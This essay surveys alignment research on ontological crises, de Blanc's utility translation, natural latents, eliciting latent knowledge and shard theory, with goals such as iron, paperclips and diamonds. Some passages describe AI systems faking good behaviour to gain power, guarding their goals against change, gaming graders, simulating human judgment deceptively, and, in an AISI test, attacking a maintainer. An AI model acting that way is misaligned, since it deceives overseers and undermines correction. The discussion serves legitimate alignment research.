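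One online analysis of failed ontological crises rates the danger from such an agent as low if its new utility function leaves it no way to affect its score. Commenters were less sure, since the agent could still gather resources in case it found a way. One pointed out that an agent that wanted only to move a speck of dust on a distant planet, which almost certainly doesn't exist, would take over the universe on the off-chance that it did. The analysis gives its highest danger rating to a new goal that resembles the old one but is heavily distorted, because people would find the change hard to notice. For instance, a machine whose idea of iron had come to include cobalt might build ordinary steelworks for years.

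Physicists have described matter in terms of quantum fields for only about a century, and something else may underlie those fields. Yudkowsky therefore wants a design that doesn't depend on knowing the basic ingredients of the universe. If a design does depend on that knowledge, he wants its makers to mark the assumption clearly.

### Whether carbon-14 is carbon

A sensible agent that discovered nuclear physics would conclude that carbon atoms had always been atoms with six protons, and would keep making diamonds. Yudkowsky calls this step *utility rebinding*. The agent would still have to decide whether carbon-14 counts, which its old goal didn't cover. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12, but it is radioactive and has two more neutrons, which make it heavier.

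The iron counterpart is iron-60, which has four more neutrons than iron-56. It can take the same place in a crystal, but half of any sample decays into cobalt in about 2.6 million years. Physicists can measure its mass, lifetime and distance from neighbouring atoms, but those measurements won't settle whether iron-60 is worth having. A person who wanted iron for its strength would include it, while one who wanted a monument to last a billion years would not.

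Counting iron-60 would make little difference to the score of a maximizer that scores by the atom-second, because iron-60 soon decays. The stable isotopes matter much more. If the new rule counts only iron-56, the other 8% of the Earth's iron, about twice the mass of the Moon, is worthless until the machine converts it. If every isotope counts equally, the machine would favor the lightest. Both rules are consistent with the old instruction to count atoms of type 26.

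Yudkowsky compares this with deciding how much to care about chimpanzees. We are used to valuing whole human minds, and then we learn that minds have parts and that chimpanzees have some of them. Even if scientists knew everything about a chimpanzee's brain and abilities, people would still have to decide whether a mind with empathy and planning, but without our kind of language, belongs in the category they care about.

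The machine could ask its programmers whenever it was unsure, but only if its goal identified them. If the goal describes them as things made of carbon atoms, the same change in the machine's description of matter could leave it unable to find them. Yudkowsky suggests separating the formal problem from the difficult cases. A method might first show how to rebind "carbon" in a world with only carbon-12, and then how to recognize the borderline cases that people should settle.

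### De Blanc's translation

De Blanc had already proposed a formula for rebinding, though only for very small worlds. His models have a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading that depends on that state. For each action $x$, a matrix $T^x$ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A matrix $A$ gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model has matrices $T_0^x$ and $A_0$, and the new one has $T_1^x$ and $A_1$. Both models have the same actions and readings.

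The agent's utility function $U$ assigns a number to each old state. To evaluate a new state, the agent needs a map $\phi$ that translates new states into old ones. De Blanc makes the map *stochastic*, which means that each new state corresponds to a set of probabilities over old states. The translated utility $U \circ \phi$ is then an average:

$$U'(s') = \sum_{s} \phi(s \mid s')\,U(s)$$

Here $s'$ is a new state and $s$ runs over the old ones.

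To find $\phi$, de Blanc requires each model to be able to stand in for the other as well as possible. He also uses a map in the opposite direction, which he writes as $\phi^{-1}$ even though it need not be a true inverse. A search program adjusts both maps to make this total as small as it can:

$$\sum_x D\big(T_1^x \,\|\, \phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi\big) + D\big(A_1 \,\|\, A_0\phi\big) + \sum_x D\big(T_0^x \,\|\, \phi\,T_1^x\phi^{-1}\big) + D\big(A_0 \,\|\, A_1\phi^{-1}\big)$$

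The first term starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, lets the old model predict the result of an action, and translates the prediction back. The term is small if this detour gives nearly the same answer as the new model. The second term checks whether the old model, given the translated state, predicts the right sensor readings. The other two terms make the same checks in the opposite direction. (The paper prints an extra factor in both sensor terms, apparently by mistake, since the matrices would not fit together. The version here follows its description in words.)

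$D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. For two matrices $P$ and $Q$, de Blanc adds it up over the columns:

$$D(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_j \sum_i P_{ij}\log\frac{P_{ij}}{Q_{ij}}$$

It is zero when the matrices are identical and infinite when $Q$ rules out something that $P$ allows.

### A corridor with five positions

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four positions. It can step left or right, and it stays put if it walks into an end wall. It can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end, which scores 1, while every other position scores 0.

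The agent then discovers that the corridor has five positions. De Blanc's program began with random maps and kept making small changes that lowered the total. It sometimes got stuck on poorer solutions, so he ran it ten times and kept the best result.

| New position | What the agent sees | Old position it corresponds to | New utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Left end | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | Neither end | 2 | 0 |
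| 3 | Neither end | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 |
| 4 | Neither end | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | Right end | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. The method produces this behavior without anyone specifying which positions correspond, because the ends give distinctive readings and a map that mismatched them would predict those readings badly.

De Blanc notes that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true of the end positions and fairly accurate for the old model's middle positions, which return to themselves about 85% of the time. It is much less true of the new model's third position, which returns to itself only 28% of the time and otherwise usually ends up in an adjacent position. The old model has no state for the exact middle of the corridor, so translating through it loses that information.

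He calls the method ad hoc and too slow for large models. A cubic nanometre of iron contains about 85 atoms. If each atom could be in only ten places, the model would have 10⁸⁵ states, and $\phi$ would need a column for each. The method also determines which isotopes count as iron. All the stable isotopes of iron behave almost alike in chemical experiments, so if the old model covered only such experiments, $\phi$ would translate them all into "iron" and every one would count. For somebody who wanted only iron-56, the resulting goal would be wrong even though $\phi$ had worked perfectly.

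### Choosing among translations

One reader of the paper objected that the translated utility may not be what the agent really wants. Suppose the old model has positions 0 to 9 on a line, the new one has positions 0 to 99, and the agent wants to get as far along as possible. If $\phi$ divides each new position by ten and rounds down, then

$$U'(x) = \lfloor x/10 \rfloor$$

The score rises in steps. Positions 90 to 99 all score 9, so the agent stops at 90 even though it could now see how to go further.

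The reply was that $\phi$ can be stochastic, so the score can change smoothly as the probabilities do. With de Blanc's own map, if the four old positions in the corridor had scored 0, 1, 2 and 3, the five new ones would score about 0, 1, 1.5, 2 and 3, so the score would rise at every step. But de Blanc's formula rewards good predictions, not smooth utilities, so in other cases the score could still stay flat and then jump.

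The reader also proposed a way to choose among translations. The agent would consider every utility function for which the *average* utility of the new states that translate to an old state equals the old state's utility. It would then pick the one it considered most plausible beforehand, favouring functions that are smooth, symmetric and simple. In a smooth function, states that one action can connect have similar utilities. In a symmetric function, rearranging the states in a way that doesn't affect how actions work doesn't affect utility either. A simple function is one that a short, fast program can calculate. On the line of 100 positions, a smooth solution, $x/10 - 0.45$, removes the staircase and sends the agent to the far end.

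These preferences seem reasonable for a line but are harder to apply to iron. Smoothness favours partial credit for atoms with missing neighbours, even though that gives molten iron a score. Simplicity favours "26 protons" over a list of approved isotopes, regardless of what the author wanted. The reader accepted that no mathematical rule would settle everything, and that the machine's designer has to give it good preferences about preferences as well as a good goal.

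The same reader thought de Blanc was working too hard to find $\phi$, since the evidence for a new theory usually suggests the translation as well. For example, X-ray experiments in 1913 showed that each element has its own nuclear charge and that iron's is 26, so the physicists learning what atoms are made of also learned which atoms were iron.

### Which goal new physics would damage

The iron goal is defined in terms of nuclei and the distances between them, so a change in how physics describes matter at that level affects the goal directly. Paperclips are everyday objects. Office workers were using them before physicists discovered the atomic nucleus in 1911, and quantum mechanics did not change which objects count as paperclips.

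| What the machine learns | Effect on the iron goal | Effect on the paperclip goal |
|---|---|---|
| Atoms contain protons and neutrons | Someone must choose which isotopes count | None |
| Nuclei have no exact positions | The test must use average distances | None |
| Moving clocks run slow | Someone must choose whose seconds count | The same, if clips score by the second |
| Offices have stopped using paper | None | Definitions based on use may exclude every clip |

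Relativity affects both goals because both can add up value over time. A clip travelling at 99% of the speed of light would take seven times as long to rust, as measured by a stationary clock, so a rule that used stationary clocks would reward accelerating clips to near the speed of light, although this would usually take too much energy to be worthwhile. Yudkowsky's diamond formula avoids this by using each atom's own clock, but he already knew about relativity when he wrote it.

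New physics would not change which ordinary objects count as paperclips, but a maximizer may not make ordinary paperclips. If the goal defines a paperclip by its shape, the maximizer would make each one by bending a chain of perhaps a hundred atoms, and at that size the meaning of "shape" depends on quantum mechanics. The goal would also remain vague about borderline cases, which no discovery about matter would settle.

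A machine's ontology can also change without new physics. According to Arbital, a realistic machine would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when building a reactor. It would probably find a more efficient way to represent diamonds long before it discovered what underlies quarks. Such a change could affect either goal, and the paperclip goal might well be disrupted first if the machine reorganized its model of everyday objects while its model of chemistry stayed the same.

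### If nobody writes the definition by hand

In comments on the Arbital article, Christiano objected that the problem seemed to be an artifact of the diamond example. Diamond is so easy to define, he said, that people are tempted to write out a model of the world and point to the diamond in it. He thought this approach was clearly a dead end for any goal people care about, and almost as clearly one for diamond. He argued that a machine that had learned from experience what a programmer is could use the same method to learn it again under a new theory of physics. More likely, its beliefs about what "programmer" refers to would simply change along with its other beliefs. Six months later he still considered the objection serious and reported that Bostrom had made it independently.

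The history of chemistry supports him. Chemists could still identify iron after they learned about nuclei, because besides its atomic weight they had samples and knew how it rusts, melts and responds to a magnet. A machine with the same variety of evidence should be able to do the same. AIXI-atomic and de Blanc's matrices would then have little relevance to the machines people actually build.

Christiano allowed that getting agents to care about things in the world was still a real problem. Learning from samples doesn't remove it, since a machine trained on labelled bins can learn to value the camera's count instead of the clips. Samples also don't settle how to treat iron-60 or a clip of a hundred atoms if nobody included them. Designers no longer have to write a definition, but they have to find out which concept the machine has learned and how it would extend that concept to new cases.

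### Pointing at things that may not exist

Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, describes the human side of this difficulty in *The Pointers Problem*. People care about things such as trees and other people's happiness, which they infer from what they see and hear. Statisticians call these *latent variables*, quantities in a model that nobody observes directly. People care about the true values of these variables, not only their estimates of them. For example, someone may hope that a friend who vanished ten years ago is living happily, even though they may never find out.

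Wentworth asks what an AI should do for someone who values the happiness of ghosts. The person wants ghosts to actually be happy, so telling the person a comforting story would not achieve the goal, but no ghosts exist for the AI to help. A goal about phlogiston, the substance that eighteenth-century chemists thought burning materials gave off, would fail for the same reason. An AI that adopts the person's model of the world may predict badly, but a better model may not contain the things the person values.

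Wentworth expects even an alien to notice that you can learn a lot about other trees by studying one, because the pattern is in the world and helps anyone making predictions. This is the idea behind *natural abstractions*, the hypothesis that very different minds in the same environment tend to arrive at many of the same concepts. If iron crystals and paperclips are natural abstractions, a new ontology will probably include them.

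Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, work out when such a translation is guaranteed. They imagine two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two parts of the world, $X_1$ and $X_2$, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each agent's latent variable must account for everything the two parts have in common. For Alice's variable $\Lambda$, this means

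$$P(X_1, X_2 \mid \Lambda) = P(X_1 \mid \Lambda)\,P(X_2 \mid \Lambda)$$

They call this condition *mediation*. The other condition, *redundancy*, is that either part alone is enough to work out $\Lambda$:

$$\Lambda = f_1(X_1) = f_2(X_2)$$

A variable that meets both conditions is a *natural latent*. Wentworth and Lorell prove that Alice can be sure of expressing her variable in terms of Bob's, whatever his is, exactly when hers is a natural latent. If the parts $X_1$ and $X_2$ each reveal $\Lambda$, they have that information in common, so any variable Bob uses to explain what they have in common must contain it. Conversely, Bob could use either $X_1$ or $X_2$ itself as his variable, so Alice can be sure of expressing hers in terms of his only if she can determine it from either part alone.

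The theorem also covers real cases, which meet its conditions only approximately. In one example, someone flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times, notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then flips it another 1,000 times. The second batch nearly always gives the same answer, so seeing it leaves, on average, 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the first answer, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The theorem guarantees that anyone who knows the coin's bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the first answer.

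Temperature is their standard example. Two well-separated parts of a gas at equilibrium have the same temperature, and once you know it, you can learn almost nothing more about the atoms in one part by examining those in the other. De Blanc's temperature-keeping agent should therefore be able to translate its goal, provided its quantum theory explains what the parts have in common. The crystal pattern of iron seems to qualify for a similar reason. The rows of atoms in two distant pieces of one crystal have the same spacing and direction, while the atoms themselves vibrate almost independently.

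A box of standard paperclips might also pass, since you can tell from any clip in it what wire and shape the others have, but the broader concept of a paperclip may not. *A Test Suite for Concepts*, published online in June 2026, criticizes work on natural latents for repeatedly using gases and dogs as examples and rarely trying anything as vague as friendship. A commenter proposed adding chairs, but worried that "chair" may not be natural at all. Stools, rocking chairs and airplane seats differ physically, but one person can sit on any of them. Brass, plastic and triangular clips are likewise united mainly by what people do with them.

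The theorem guarantees that the information is somewhere in Bob's model, but Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that the agents still have to find out which word goes with which variable. Even a perfect match for the crystal pattern wouldn't settle whether iron-60 counts.

### Asking the machine what it knows

Christiano later returned to ontology identification from another direction. He was looking for ways to learn what a dangerous trained system knows without building the system, and found that people might not be able to use its knowledge even if they had it. Christiano, Cotra and Xu set out this result in *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), written for the Alignment Research Center, which describes the core difficulty as mapping between an AI's model of the world and a human's.

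"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" uses the example of an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what a camera will show after each possible plan, and people choose the plans whose forecasts look good. A thief might replace the diamond with a fake or put a screen in front of the camera. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor has to represent the trick internally. The researchers want to train a second part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer questions such as whether the diamond is still there.

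People can train the reporter only on cases in which they know the answer. Two very different reporters would do perfectly on those cases:

- The *direct translator* finds the diamond in the predictor's model and reports where it is.
- The *human simulator* works out what a person would conclude from the video, and says that.

They disagree only when a trick is good enough to fool people, which is exactly when an honest answer matters.

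The direct translator does the same job as de Blanc's $\phi$. A person might think of the diamond as being in the vault, in a robber's bag or out of the country, while the predictor records what is at every point in space. The translator goes through the points, finds the diamond and picks the matching description. De Blanc could fit his map to two complete models with clear labels, whereas these researchers have to find one inside a network that nobody designed by hand.

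Preferring the simpler reporter might not rule out the dishonest human simulator, even though the simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning. Christiano and colleagues point out that the predictor might describe matter in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields. Each extra layer between its physics and ours could make the direct translator longer, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size, so the human simulator could eventually become the simpler reporter. They find a penalty on computing time more promising, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done, but they leave open whether it would be enough.

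Another idea is to have a program search for changes to the human model of the world that help people predict better, so that people can label the hard cases themselves. In the worst case, the model that predicts best doesn't include familiar concepts such as "diamond" and "robber", so people who adopt it could predict the video perfectly but still not know whether anyone stole anything.

They think a clean break in physics, with humans thinking in atoms and an AI in vibrating strings, is a useful picture but not very likely. They worry more about messy mismatches, in which parts of the AI's reasoning match no concept people would recognize. They also mention an AI that makes long-term predictions from its own principles of sociology, without reference to what individual people believe or want. Such an AI might forecast the demand for stationery without representing a single paperclip, so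 protecting the paperclip goal from changes in physics would help little.

An honest translator would also have to know how far to stretch a concept. One online essay describes a hypothetical surgery that turns every molecule in a dog's body into its mirror image. The dog seems healthy but starves, because it can't digest any food on Earth. A mirror-image diamond or paperclip, however, would be as good as the original. To decide when a mirror image still counts, the machine needs to know what people value in the thing. A commenter suggested that the translator could answer "ambiguous" in such cases, which would be enough if the machine could then choose plans that avoid ambiguous outcomes.

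### Whether models share human concepts

If trained networks learned human concepts on their own, much of this difficulty would disappear. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which is that networks converge on the same internal representation of the world as they grow, even when some learn from text and others from images. Wentworth and Lorell cite this work as evidence that different minds share concepts.

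In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found that part of the apparent agreement between networks came from how researchers had measured it. Some common measures rise with the number of values a network uses to represent each item, even when the two networks have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which for two 30-layer networks means choosing the highest of 900 scores, any of which could be high by chance.

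To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the items, so that one network's representation of a dog might be paired with the other's representation of a bridge. They repeated the whole comparison, including the choice of the best layers, many times and counted only agreement that exceeded what shuffling usually produced. Agreement on the overall arrangement of items largely disappeared, but the networks still agreed about which items are near one another. For example, two networks might both place paperclips close to staples without agreeing on how close.

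Later work disputes how much of the larger structure is missing. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) found that networks agree on relations across the whole set of items, but that agreement weakens as the test requires more exact distances. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting for the best match over layers can itself remove the signs of global agreement, so they regard the question as open. In *Beyond Linear Concepts* (2026), concepts matched closely between Qwen models of different sizes but only weakly between models from different families. Concepts also shifted during training, most when developers first fine-tuned a raw language model on example answers. A developer who had located "paperclip" in the raw model might therefore have to look for it again after fine-tuning.

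Agreement between networks would help people only if the networks also agreed with people. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models* (2025) compared over 75 models with people on judgments of similarity among three objects at a time. None of the standard benchmarks fully accounted for how well a model matched human judgments, so a high benchmark score is an unreliable sign of human-like concepts. The study used everyday objects, for which agreement should be easiest, but unusual cases, such as a paperclip made of a hundred atoms, matter more for a maximizer.

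The match is less close for abstract ideas and figures of speech. When models in *The Grounding Gap* (2026) listed properties of abstract concepts, they gave more word associations than people did and fewer feelings and inner states. The models resembled one another much more than they resembled humans. In *Representational Similarity Alignment of Figurative Language in Humans and Large Language Models* (2026), models' ratings of sentences correlated fairly well with people's, but the pattern of similarities among the sentences matched less well. A model can therefore rate each item much as people do while the concept behind the rating differs. Christiano and colleagues saw the same risk in training a reporter on easy questions.

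*Large language models selectively converge with human-shared neural semantic representations* (2026) compared five models with people on ten aspects of meaning, including movement, space and emotion, and found that they agreed on some aspects but not others. It also notes that models remain weak at the parts of human concepts that come from sensing and moving. The concept of a paperclip has such a part, since people know by feel whether a clip will grip.

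Some of what models have learned may have no human name. *Discussing Learned Concepts with Language Models* argues that existing languages can't adequately describe what happens inside these systems, and proposes inventing new words that people and models can both use. For a goal about matter, this would reverse de Blanc's method, since people would learn the machine's ontology and restate what they want in its terms.

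## Getting the goal into a trained system

The formulas for iron crystals and paperclips assume that a programmer can put them into the machine. A language model has no place for such a formula. Developers train a network to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in an enormous amount of text. Then they train it further on example answers and reward the answers and actions they like. At each step, a procedure called *gradient descent* calculates how a tiny change to each of the network's billions of numbers, or *weights*, would affect its score, then shifts each weight slightly in the direction that improves the score. The finished system has no line of code that specifies its goal, and someone who wants paperclips asks for them in English.

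Developers do write down how a system should behave, but in prose. OpenAI does this in a public document called the Model Spec, which it reorganized in October 2026 around five values: faithfulness to what people intend, limiting harm, honesty, human agency and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. OpenAI explains in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* that models should serve what people value, within firm limits it sets, and should usually treat instructions as the best evidence of what people value. OpenAI also removed much of its detailed advice on style, because more capable models need judgment in cases that no instruction covers.

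An office manager who orders paperclips from such a system doesn't have to explain how to bend wire. But the system has to understand what the manager means, including unstated limits such as not cutting up the neighbours' cars for steel, and act on that understanding when nobody is checking.

### Understanding a goal and pursuing it

Older writing on AI safety treated the first requirement as a serious obstacle. Soares warned in *The Value Learning Problem* that a superintelligent machine would act as programmed, and that the program might not match its makers' intentions well. In a story by Yudkowsky, someone asks a wish-granting device to move their mother away from the centre of a burning building, and it throws her out.

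*Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (Barnett, 2023) argues that such fears should now count for less. GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, generally did what people meant rather than what they literally said, and it gave reasonable answers to ethical questions. Barnett accepts that MIRI never expected a superintelligence to misunderstand people, but he claims it did expect trouble writing an explicit function that rates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person would. A model that openly answers questions about outcomes comes close to being that function. Barnett doesn't claim that GPT-4 cares about the answers.

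For ordinary paperclips, nobody seems to need to choose among the competing definitions, because a language model can explain why a staple, a one-pound figurine or a clip too soft to grip paper wouldn't count.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people approve of. He thought the complexity of human values mattered because the more complicated a goal is, the more has to go right to get it into a machine's *preferences*. He compared better predictions to smoother ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine. Another defender of this view pointed out that training can correct false beliefs because they lead to failed predictions, but a machine with bad preferences can predict the stars as well as anyone.

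One participant in the debate summarized Barnett's position as a very short program that calls GPT and asks it what's good. A critic answered that "dial a random phone number and ask the person who answers" is just as short, and that nobody thinks it solves the problem. Others found the comparison unfair because a stranger on the phone is slower than the machine and lacks its context, while a language model built into the machine could use all the machine's information. That is an advantage, but the machine still has to act on the model's answer.

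Another commenter argued that the intended goal's simplicity matters only in comparison with that of rival goals. Suppose that, given the information already in a network, it takes 20 more bits to specify "make what the user means by paperclips" and 15 to specify "get a high score from the grader". If each extra bit halves the odds that training produces a goal, the odds favour the high-score goal by $2^5$, or 32 to 1. A network with more information might need ten fewer bits for each goal, but the odds would still be 32 to 1.

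Barnett's function would also be risky to maximize. A machine searching for the world that a language model rates highest would also search worlds that the model rates too highly by mistake, and it could choose one of them. A mistake that never comes up in office work could then determine what happens to a planet.

A model can understand that an action is harmful and still take it. In the replays of AISI's test, Mythos 5 usually called its attack on the maintainer harmful when asked, but carried on anyway. Training may have made this less common in later models.

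Barnett's argument therefore weakens the factory story, in which a machine misses what people take for granted, more than it weakens Yudkowsky's version. One commenter raised a difficulty for Yudkowsky's side by asking how anyone knows that a model only predicts human preferences and doesn't share them. Neither side has a test that would settle this.

### Why training might produce an alien goal

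Yudkowsky and Soares give the current form of the argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They describe modern AIs as grown, not crafted. Training rewards behaviour, and many inner drives could produce the same behaviour during training. Their main precedent is evolution, which selected our ancestors for passing on their genes. It gave them a taste for sweet food because sugar was a good source of energy, but their descendants invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides almost no energy. An AI trained to be helpful might likewise come to want something that accompanied helpfulness in training. With enough power, it could get that thing in a form that involves no people.

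Children often turn out better than this argument might suggest. Scott Alexander, a writer on psychiatry and AI, and Yudkowsky discussed a child whose parents punish it for stealing. The child could learn "don't steal" or only "don't get caught stealing". Most children learn the first lesson at least in part, and Alexander asked why an AI wouldn't do the same.

Yudkowsky answered that children are born with the necessary parts. Some animals grow thicker fur in cold weather, but the cold doesn't contain the instructions for making fur. He estimated that only about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome describe how to wire a brain with 100 trillion connections. With so little room, evolution had to reuse existing parts. A brain that predicts other people by pretending to be them can come to feel some of what they feel with little added genetic information, and this helps it make friends and collect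 favours. Gradient descent adjusts an enormous network directly, without that shortage of space, so he sees no reason for it to arrive at the same solution.

Quintin Pope, a machine learning researcher, thinks AI training should be compared with how each person acquires goals through experience, not with evolution, which shaped the brain's learning and reward systems. We have billions of examples of people acquiring goals this way. Someone who grew up loving dogs would be very unlikely to use great power to eliminate them. If their brain had rewarded time with dogs a little more strongly, they would be slightly fonder of dogs, but they wouldn't fill the universe with microscopic dog faces.

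A critic replied that this works only because evolution had already supplied the reward system. Pope answered that people blind from birth lack many rewards connected with sight and still develop ordinary human values. So the process can't be extremely delicate, though a blind person's brain is still far more like other people's brains than a language model is.

*My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”* advises against rewarding AIs for bad actions. One reader objected that this assumes developers are trying to build a well-behaved AI. Even developers who are trying sometimes reward bad actions by accident, such as when a model cheats its grader.

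Pope and Nora Belrose, another machine learning researcher, add that developers have much more control than evolution or parents do, because they choose the training data and can read and change every weight. Critics reply that developers can read the weights without understanding them. Belrose and Pope also reject the argument that training will probably produce a bad goal because bad goals vastly outnumber good ones. By the same reasoning, networks would nearly always fail on new examples, since there are far more ways to memorize the training data than to learn the pattern behind it. In practice, networks usually generalize well.

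This is a good reply to simple counting, but it doesn't show that an AI's goals will survive everything that happens after training. One commenter, who also found the evolution argument weak, offered a toy calculation in which a machine keeps 95% of its goals each time it improves itself. After 100 rounds it keeps $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.6%. The 95% is invented, and a machine that wanted to preserve its goals would try to keep more of them.

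*How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* takes a position between the two camps. It argues that AIs with alien motives might be reliable enough for practical use, as image classifiers can be even though they make mistakes no person would make. The essay is more optimistic about this than Yudkowsky and Soares, but it considers relying on such AIs extremely dangerous once they are smarter than people. Even one defender of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, who is about as pessimistic as they are, wrote that a non-expert who finishes it equally pessimistic has made an error, because no single book on such a disputed subject should make anyone that sure.

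### Why the goal might be a tiny pattern

An alien goal could be about almost anything, so expecting it to be about squiggles requires a further argument. The AI researcher Richard Ngo reconstructed one in 2024, but said that he didn't necessarily endorse it and that Yudkowsky might not either.

Ngo's first premise is that greater intelligence requires more compressed representations. To describe a picture of a chessboard, a system can store the colour of every pixel or the rule that the squares alternate. On this view, intelligence is largely skill at finding such rules. Ngo cites the success of networks trained to predict their own data, and Hutter's prize for compressing text is based on the same idea.

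His second premise is that the simplest goals are decomposable and broad in scope. A decomposable goal is simpler because it doesn't have to specify how different regions interact. A broad goal is also simpler to describe. "As many squiggles as possible in this room" requires a definition of a room that handles all the awkward cases, while "as many as possible everywhere I can reach" can be defined using only physics.

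If an AI's representations keep getting simpler and its goals are among them, those goals should drift towards small patterns repeated everywhere. Training might not stop this drift. Developers would penalize a machine that made squiggles, but a machine that understood its situation could behave well in order to be trusted with more power later. Almost any broad goal would then lead to the same good behaviour, so the usual pressure in training towards simpler networks could simplify the goal without anyone noticing.

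Ngo compares the result to an extreme form of utilitarianism. Some utilitarians replace honesty, dignity and friendship with the single aim of maximizing pleasure, and a few talk about filling the universe with whatever arrangement of matter produces the most pleasure.

By this argument, making iron crystal is a simpler goal than making paperclips, because it is decomposable over much smaller regions. A machine trained to make paperclips might therefore drift towards making iron crystals, or some other short pattern of atoms that its paperclips had in common.

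Several readers thought the argument failed at the step from representations to goals. They noted that a compressed photograph of a paperclip still shows a paperclip. Similarly, they argued, a machine that finds a shorter way to represent its goal should translate the old goal as faithfully as it can, as de Blanc's map tries to do. Ngo answered that minds don't separate goals cleanly from beliefs, and that people simplify their moral views much as they simplify their theories.

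Another reader accepted that a smarter mind may represent each idea more compactly, but noted that it also has more ideas. Dogs are smarter than single-celled organisms and have more complicated goals, and people have more complicated goals than dogs. The mathematician Terence Tao wants to prove theorems that most people can't even read. This seems the more damaging reply, because it means the conclusion doesn't follow even if the first premise is true.

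Yudkowsky is unsure of the prediction. He puts the chance of tiny squiggles at roughly one in four, and has said he wouldn't be shocked if an AI's goals turned out far more complicated than ours. That could happen if gradient descent created preferences faster than evolution and childhood do, and many of them survived the AI's later reflection. His warning doesn't depend on whether what the AI makes is simple or small.

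### Training a machine to want diamonds

Turner (2022), in *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, tried to describe how ordinary training could produce a machine that really values diamonds. The machine in his story kills everyone, which he allows because the exercise tests only whether people can choose what a machine wants. Turner thinks of a trained mind as a collection of *shards*, learned influences on decisions that become active in particular situations. His training plan has these steps:

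1. Train a large network to predict text, images and other data, with more about diamonds than usual, so that it forms the concept of a diamond.
2. Teach it to control a robot by imitating people, some of whom walk towards diamonds because they want them.
3. Reward it for approaching diamonds. The easiest change for gradient descent to make is probably a link from "diamond nearby" to "approach".
4. Put other objects where the diamonds were and penalize it for approaching them, so that it doesn't learn to like shiny things in general. Do this early, before it can understand the training and fake its preferences.
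5. Put diamonds at the end of harder and harder tasks, such as mazes and games of chess, so that its growing skills serve the diamond shard.
6. Offer it gambles. Penalize it for taking two certain diamonds and reward it for taking a 50% chance of five, which is worth 2.5 on average.

The machine eventually understands its own training and starts to protect its goal, for the same reason a paperclip maximizer would. If its values shift, it might restore an earlier copy of itself. Its shards then resolve their conflicts by combining into a single utility function that gives diamonds the most weight.

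Nobody has to define diamond, because the machine steers towards typical examples using a concept it learned from data. This reverses the earlier ranking of iron and paperclips, since iron crystal is easier to define but harder to teach. A trainer can swap in staples and hairpins, which the network can already distinguish from paperclips. But nearly all solid iron is crystalline, so ordinary examples would not separate "iron crystal" from "solid iron". The trainer would have to include metallic glass, an alloy whose atoms have no regular pattern, and give the machine an instrument that could distinguish it from crystal.

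In *Contra shard theory in the context of the diamond maximizer*, Soares objected that rewarding a robot for approaching diamonds doesn't make it intelligent, and that once the tasks require real thought, the rewards will also strengthen drives towards understanding the world or using memory efficiently. He added that the machine may pick up an interest in glitter, in the way jewellers cut stones, or in being *near* diamonds rather than in there being many of them.

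Soares thinks the worst problem arises when the machine reflects on its values. People feel strongly about someone in front of them and much less about a thousand strangers, but on reflection they might decide to care more about the strangers or less about the person nearby. The stronger feeling doesn't always prevail, so a strong diamond shard in training doesn't guarantee a diamond goal after reflection. Soares finds no argument in Turner's essay that the diamond shard would prevail.

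Turner replied that the machine could want to be near diamonds and also want diamonds to exist. He agreed that the diamond shard might not form properly and considers this a main way his story could fail, but he expects fairly simple measures to solve it. His list of open questions includes a version of the ontology problem. A machine that thought it was a robot might discover that it is software spread over many computers, and it isn't clear what being "near" a diamond would then mean.

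The two also disagree about what would count as success. Soares values Yudkowsky's original problem of building a maximizer as a test of whether anyone understands how to direct a mind toward a chosen goal. By that standard, a machine that makes many diamonds but also spends resources on games and glitter has failed. Turner added a note in December 2022 saying that he wasn't trying to build a maximizer, and that getting an agent to settle on maximizing one quantity, such as the number of diamonds, seems "extremely hard and anti-natural". If he is right, a pure paperclip maximizer would be hard to build even on purpose, but a machine that pursued many goals besides making paperclips could still use up the planet.

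### Whether trained systems have lasting goals

Yudkowsky, Ngo and Turner all expect a capable machine to end up with fairly stable goals. Sohl-Dickstein (2023) questioned this, pointing out that the paperclip story assumes a *supercoherent* machine, one that does everything in service of one narrow goal. Humans are the most intelligent animals and often undermine their own plans, so a very intelligent AI might also be what he calls a hot mess.

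Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, turned this idea into a measurement. They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

$$\text{error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Bias is how far the model's average result is from the right one, and variance is how much its results differ from one another. *Error-incoherence* is the share of the error that comes from variance.

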